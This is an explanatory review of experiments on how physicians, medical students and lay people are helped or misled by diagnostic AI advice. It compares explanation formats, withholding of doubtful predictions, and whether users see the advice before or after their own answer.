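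People may also fail to notice when an AI's accuracy changes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians used a diagnostic AI that became less reliable during the session. Afterwards, only 12.5 percent reported noticing this, and 37.5 percent did when asked directly whether the system had changed. On average, their trust in the AI and their confidence fell slightly. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's became less confident in their first diagnoses, although these did not become less accurate. They seem to have blamed themselves for some of the AI's unreliability.

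The kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), volunteers on a citizen-science website watched clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decided whether each vessel was flowing or blocked. They received advice from three simulated AIs that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they found it easier to reject an AI's advice when it called a flowing vessel blocked. An AI tuned to make mostly that mistake improved their accuracy.

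Novices in this experiment improved with AI advice but did not reach the AI's accuracy, and highly proficient volunteers mostly held steady or improved. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI, some of whom became more accurate and others less. Based on the formula, this may be because they have many right answers to lose and many mistakes to fix, so a small difference in how well someone tells good advice from bad can determine whether their accuracy rises or falls.

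### Withholding doubtful advice

A system could show people fewer wrong recommendations by withholding those it is likely to get wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with the 259 clinicians whose experience with AI tools seemed to affect their results. The clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. Each cause has its own treatment, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. An AI estimated how likely each cause was.

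Every clinician treated three patients alone and then six with the AI. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's estimates was mostly wrong. About half the clinicians saw every estimate. The others saw some estimates replaced by a message that the model deferred to them. The researchers chose which estimates to withhold by looking at the correct diagnoses, and also withheld a few correct ones to make the system imperfect. A real system would have to choose based on its own uncertainty, and would choose less accurately.

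The results below cover only the estimates in the doubtful group, of which about one in ten was right.

| | Clinicians alone | Wrong estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as they did with wrong advice. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld estimate was no evidence either way, but the estimates still on screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. In acute respiratory failure a missed treatment can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one, so the higher overall accuracy may not have made patients safer.

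In theory, withholding doubtful estimates works like using a more accurate AI. The AI was right on about 74 percent of all its estimates and 91 percent of those it always showed. If people decided as they would without the AI whenever it withheld an estimate, Owen's average gain would rise from about 11 points to 18, and Ruth's from 1 to 4. The missed treatments suggest that real users would gain less.

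Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Working alone, the second group was no less accurate on these estimates (66 percent against 62), but wrong advice lowered its accuracy by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. Withholding the advice recovered 13 of those points for the second group and only 2 for physicians. This somewhat supports the view that familiarity protects against wrong advice, since physicians did not start out more accurate. However, the second group had only 66 members, and the researchers did not test the comparison for significance because the study was too small.

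### How much of the disagreement this explains

Much of the evidence that people least familiar with a domain gain most from AI comes from averages over cases where the AI was usually right, while the evidence that familiarity protects against AI errors comes from separate analysis of the cases where it was wrong. Both findings hold for Owen and Ruth, so they need not conflict. The formula also fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that the AI's error on a case predicted a radiologist's gain much better than the radiologist's background did.

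The AI's error rate can't fully explain the differences in results, because the two experiments with perfect advice also differed. In the Turkish study, the specialists' higher rate of adopting the advice on subtle cases mattered more.

For the diabetes experiment, the formula implies that any difference in gain was probably too small to detect. Suppose familiar participants were 5 percentage points more accurate alone and everyone had the average adoption and retention rates. With an AI that was right 77.5 percent of the time, unfamiliar participants would gain about 2 points more than familiar ones. Detecting that difference would take nearly 180 people in each group, and Chen and colleagues had 7 to 11. Even if familiar participants kept their right answers 20 percentage points more often than unfamiliar ones, their average accuracy would rise by only about 3 points.

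*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. If researchers published how often people at each level of familiarity followed each kind of advice, along with their unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got right and wrong, anyone could estimate the gain in accuracy from AI support at a different error rate. The estimate would be sound only if people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates when the AI improved, which would need to be tested separately.

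*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment outside medicine whose design would suit this question. People planned missions with advice that was right 65 percent of the time for one group and 90 percent for the other. Three-quarters of the trials were identical for both groups, so any difference on those trials would reflect how people responded to the adviser's reliability. A medical version would give people familiar and unfamiliar with the clinical domain the same cases at both levels of accuracy. If the familiar group's retention rate fell sharply with the better AI, an experiment in which the AI was often wrong would overstate how much familiarity protects people in a clinic where the AI is rarely wrong.

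## Whether explanations and the order of advice change who is helped

An app could give Owen the same meal recommendation with or without a reason. It could show the recommendation from the start or ask him to choose first. If a reason helps Ruth notice a mistake but makes Owen more willing to accept one, the effect of familiarity would depend on the app's design. The meal experiment included six kinds of support, but each had too few people to compare familiar and unfamiliar users.

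*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with skin disease in a much larger experiment, which recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

Every participant judged 12 photographs, twice each, with help from an AI that classified images. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four forms of advice:

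- a bare prediction, with the AI's confidence as a percentage
- the prediction and a heat map of the areas in the photograph that influenced it most
- the prediction and three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a short list of reasons written by a language model

The reasons came from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The researchers gave it the photograph and the classifier's prediction and asked it to explain that prediction, so when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote reasons for a wrong answer. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for cancer, and GPT-4V supported the prediction by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match.

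### Lay people judging moles

The lay people read a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly ten of the 12 for everyone.

Accuracy rose from 69.7 percent without AI to 75.8 percent with it. Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, which participants recognised 11 percentage points more often. They caught melanomas only 0.5 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

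| Form of advice | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall gain | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 4.8 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 5.5 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 6.3 | 61% |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 7.7 | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. For language-model explanations, the break-even AI accuracy is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) = 61 percent, assuming people respond to advice in the same way at every error rate.

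The same figures imply that lay people do better with the explanation than with the bare prediction when the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time. A less accurate AI would make their decisions worse with or without the explanation. Judged by average accuracy alone, any AI accurate enough to help lay people would therefore help them more with the explanation, even though their accuracy falls further when the AI is wrong.

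There is moderate evidence that the explanation made a difference. Compared with the prediction alone, its extra benefit when the AI was right could be chance (p = 0.18), and so could its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11). But the gap in lay people's accuracy between right and wrong advice, which reflects both effects, was 34.5 points with the explanation and 23.2 without it, a significant difference (p = 0.032).

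One wrong prediction did more harm than one right prediction did good, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, tells Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This doesn't show that people accepted wrong advice more readily, because they were right about 70 percent of the time working alone and so had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they were equally accurate on all the photographs, they corrected about 28 percent of their wrong answers after right advice when they saw only the prediction, and about 44 percent (13.4 / 30.3) when a language model also explained it. The explanations also raised the share of right answers they abandoned after wrong advice, from about 21 percent to about 30 percent (21.1 / 69.7).

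If the photographs that misled the AI were also harder for people, the rates at which lay people corrected their mistakes and abandoned their right answers were closer together. If lay people had been right on only half of those photographs without help, they would have corrected about 51 percent of their mistakes with the explanation and abandoned about 42 percent of their right answers.

The quality of the explanation, which three dermatologists scored for correctness and usefulness, mattered little. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained roughly 10 points more from a language model's reasons than from a heat map or similar photographs of equally poor quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation takes less effort to accept than a heat map, which the reader has to interpret.

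### Physicians naming skin diseases

The primary care physicians had a harder task. They entered up to three diagnoses for each photograph, most likely first, and the possible answers included 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The AI's accuracy was about 79 percent.

Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5 percent of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1 percent. AI advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

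| Form of advice | Rise in right first diagnoses | Rise in right diagnoses among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Language-model explanation | 17.7 | 36.9 |

When only their first diagnosis counted, physicians gained most from the bare prediction and least from the language model's explanation, the opposite of the order among lay people. The 8-point difference could be due to chance. When all three diagnoses counted, physicians gained most from the heat map and again least from the language model's explanation.

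With advice, the physicians listed the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases. They would have done so in about 79 percent if they had always listed the AI's prediction first. Many seem to have listed it second or third, since accuracy across all three diagnoses rose twice as much as the accuracy of the first.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the form of advice. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, with physicians checking the AI against what they already know. But the physicians saw only roughly 380 wrong predictions in total, about two and a half each, and at their usual accuracy they would have been right without AI on only about 44 of those cases. If they had abandoned 30 percent of those correct answers, as lay people may have done, their accuracy on the 380 cases would have fallen by 3 or 4 points, too little for this experiment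 to detect reliably.

Accuracy also doesn't capture the most common way of following wrong advice on this task, since a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis scores zero both times. Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind, but here that diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

The reasons did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, the language model's reasons worsened this match when the AI was wrong.

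### Students and the most deferential users

Comparing the results for lay people and physicians can't show how medical experience affects accuracy, because the two groups had different tasks, classifiers and explanations. A person guessing between two answers has a 50 percent chance of being right, but almost no chance when guessing among hundreds. Physicians judging moles might have lost as much accuracy from wrong advice as lay people did.

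Only the comparison between physicians and medical students isolates experience, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right. After adjusting for age, reasoning skills and other factors, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

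Both results fit the view that familiarity protects against wrong advice, but the definition of deference doesn't distinguish resisting bad advice from knowing the answer. A student who knew little dermatology and ignored the AI completely would probably still get wrong every case that the AI got wrong, and so would count as deferential.

The participants answered three short puzzles that tested general reasoning, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if ten printers print ten pages in ten seconds. Each additional right answer lowered the share of deferential people by 4.4 percentage points, so two more right answers made slightly more difference than being a physician instead of a student.

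Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred most to AI were the least accurate without it. Among lay people, the deferential group was right 65.8 percent of the time before seeing advice, compared with 72.5 percent for the rest. This would be worrying, because the people who most need help would be the easiest to mislead.

The definition could produce that gap even if all lay participants were equally skilled and equally willing to follow advice. Suppose each would be right on half of the photographs the AI gets wrong when working alone, but on only a third after seeing its advice. With two such photographs, four people in nine would by chance get both wrong after seeing the advice and count as deferential. Working alone, they would have been right on an average of 0.5 of the two, and everyone else on 1.4. Over 12 photographs, that is a gap of 7.5 points, slightly more than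 the 6.7 in the real data.

Ana and Ben's meal scores had this problem, because the same photographs were used to judge both who was deferential and who was weak. Among physicians the gap was about 19 points, which is probably too large for luck alone. But a skilled physician is more likely to be right where the AI is wrong, however willing they are to take its advice.

### Seeing the advice first

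Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned people to a human-first or an AI-first version. Everyone answered twice, and AI-first users gave their second answer with the advice hidden.

The order of advice made no clear difference to accuracy by the second answer. Scores differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, and chance could easily explain both differences. The confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 3 points for lay people, but it extends to 9 points for physicians.

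The order may have affected who deferred. Among lay people, the share of deferential users was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw a language model's reasons, the share was 19 points higher. That difference represents about four people, because each of the eight combinations of order and advice had only about 19 physicians.

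The direction of the results is plausible and consistent across most of the comparisons, but the physician sample is too small to rely on. The two versions also differed in more than order, because only the human-first users could see the advice when they gave their final answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work on diagnostic software in which suggestions helped physicians before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up, whether it is right or wrong.

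If so, asking for a first decision would raise the retention rate and lower the adoption rate, and its value would depend on the AI's accuracy. Suppose Owen is right 60 percent of the time on his own, adopts correct advice in 70 percent of cases and keeps his correct answers in 40 percent. Suppose also that choosing first makes him more stubborn, so that both rates become 60 percent.

| AI accuracy | Owen's gain if he sees the advice first | Owen's gain if he chooses first |
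|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21.6 points | 19.2 points |
| 75% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 4.8 |

With these invented rates, choosing first helps Owen if the AI is right less than 75 percent of the time and hurts him slightly if it is right more often.

### Citations and step-by-step reasoning

Doctors who use language models often see the sources behind an answer or the reasoning that led to it. Those familiar with the clinical domain can check either one.

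In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the 46 physicians saw passages from guidelines and a textbook next to the model's answer. Before deciding whether to change their own answer, they marked each passage as supporting the model's answer or not. The researchers hid the source names, so the physicians could judge the passages only by their text.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to |
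|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 121 decisions | 50 decisions |
| Physician switched to the right answer | 93 (77%) | 17 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong | 23 decisions | 25 decisions |
| Physician kept the right answer | 8 (35%) | 23 (92%) |

Trusting a supported answer was sensible on average, despite the fall from 92 to 35 percent. When only the physician or only the model was right, and a passage seemed to support the model, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases (84 percent). Without apparent support, it was right in 50 of 75 (67 percent). Physicians had a net gain of 78 right answers in the supported cases and 15 in the others. The counts also imply that the model alone was right about 87.5 percent of the time, so physicians would have done even better by copying it.

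The dangerous cases are the 23 in which the physicians judged the model's answer to be supported but it was wrong. No passage could have supported a wrong answer, so the physicians must have mistaken text about the right disease or drug for proof of the claim. A dermatologist should be well placed to notice the difference, but these mistakes occurred even though 43 of the 46 physicians had finished specialist training.

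Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, and the physicians rated them after seeing the model's answer. Some physicians may have rated the citations highly because they already agreed with the answer. If so, removing the citations would not make anyone more careful.

Spitzer and colleagues varied what accompanied the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each one in their own words. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

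| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25 to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation contained errors as well as the diagnosis.)

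Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone, so the reasoning group's 7-point lead over the diagnosis-only group must have come mostly from receiving correct advice more often and accepting it more often.

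GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it did not, so the formats also differed in accuracy. After adjusting for whether the advice was right, the researchers still found better results with the reasoning format. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

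The formats ranked in the same order for general radiologists and for specialists reading cases in their own field. Among the 57 general radiologists, the reasoning format did better than the list (p = 0.011) and slightly better than the diagnosis alone (p = 0.05). The specialists were 13 points more accurate with the reasoning than without AI. Radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience showed a similar pattern.

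That is evidence against the idea that explanations help only one kind of radiologist, but it isn't a direct test of whether specialists gain more than generalists. The two groups read different sets of cases, and a radiologist who listed several fields could be in both. The participants were also all radiologists, averaging nearly 14 years of medical experience.

A language model's reasons helped the primary care physicians least and the radiologists most, possibly because the reasons were produced differently. GPT-4 wrote the radiologists' reasons while working towards its own diagnosis, so readers could notice a weak step and doubt the answer. GPT-4V wrote the physicians' reasons after another system had chosen the answer, and was instructed to list only the signs it was certain of. Reasons written to justify an answer already chosen would give readers fewer flaws to notice.

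AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in which better-written explanations made readers of chest images less likely to reject the LLM's correct suggestions but more likely to accept its wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept the wrong ones. This would be expected if familiarity protects against bad advice, but the study had only ten readers, according to a summary by RT Medical.

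Few other researchers have checked what explanations do when the AI is wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found that explanations improved decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured the effect. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those found that explanations reduced it. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 studies, which is an improvement only if the advice is reliable. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* found 20 studies of scans done at the bedside or in a local clinic, none of which tested whether explanations changed a clinician's decision.

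### Designing for different users

Xu and colleagues recommend different designs for the public and clinicians. For the public, they suggest showing the AI's uncertainty and perhaps using similar photographs instead of written reasons, because comparing pictures takes more thought. Their results give little reason to expect much from the photographs. Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 17 points with photographs and 21 with written reasons, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and right advice helped them less with photographs than with written reasons.

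They also propose that a system should detect deferential users and treat them differently, for example by asking how confident they are before they finalise an answer. Two wrong predictions per person are far too few to identify such users, as the calculation about luck shows. An app would need to record many decisions in which its advice later proved wrong, but home users rarely find out when that happens.

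Asking people for a first decision before they see the AI's advice is easier to justify. It takes a few seconds and creates a record of whether the advice changed their minds. It is most justified where the AI is often wrong or where a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with an insulin dose. When the AI is very accurate and the stakes are low, as in choosing dinner, it may slightly reduce the benefit of the advice. Zewe describes a variation in which the user gives a first diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This might preserve more of the benefit, but none of these experiments tested it.

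Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should indicate whether a cited source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. This would help both readers who know the domain and those who don't, provided that the system could distinguish the two kinds of source.

### People who know a condition from living with it

Nobody has tested whether explanations or the order of advice affect someone like Ruth differently from someone like Owen. Researchers have mostly ignored what lay participants know from experience, and have recruited clinicians when they wanted to study familiar users.

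Xu and colleagues asked the lay participants whether they had experience of skin disease. Those with experience were 6.7 points more confident in their answers than those without it, but no more accurate (a difference of −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −3.2 to 2.9). The effect of AI advice on accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

But the question covered any skin disease. A person with eczema learns a lot about creams and itching over the years, but nothing about whether a mole is cancerous. Ruth's experience is much closer to the decision she has to make. She has seen what rice does to her husband's glucose readings, so she can compare an explanation that a meal is "balanced" with what she remembers, while Owen can only judge whether it sounds right.

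Her experience could also make a bad explanation more persuasive. If an app recommended the smoothie for its fibre, which slows sugar absorption, Ruth would recognise a fact she often relies on and might overlook how much sugar the smoothie contained. The dermatologists who accepted a citation about the right disease seem to have made a similar mistake.
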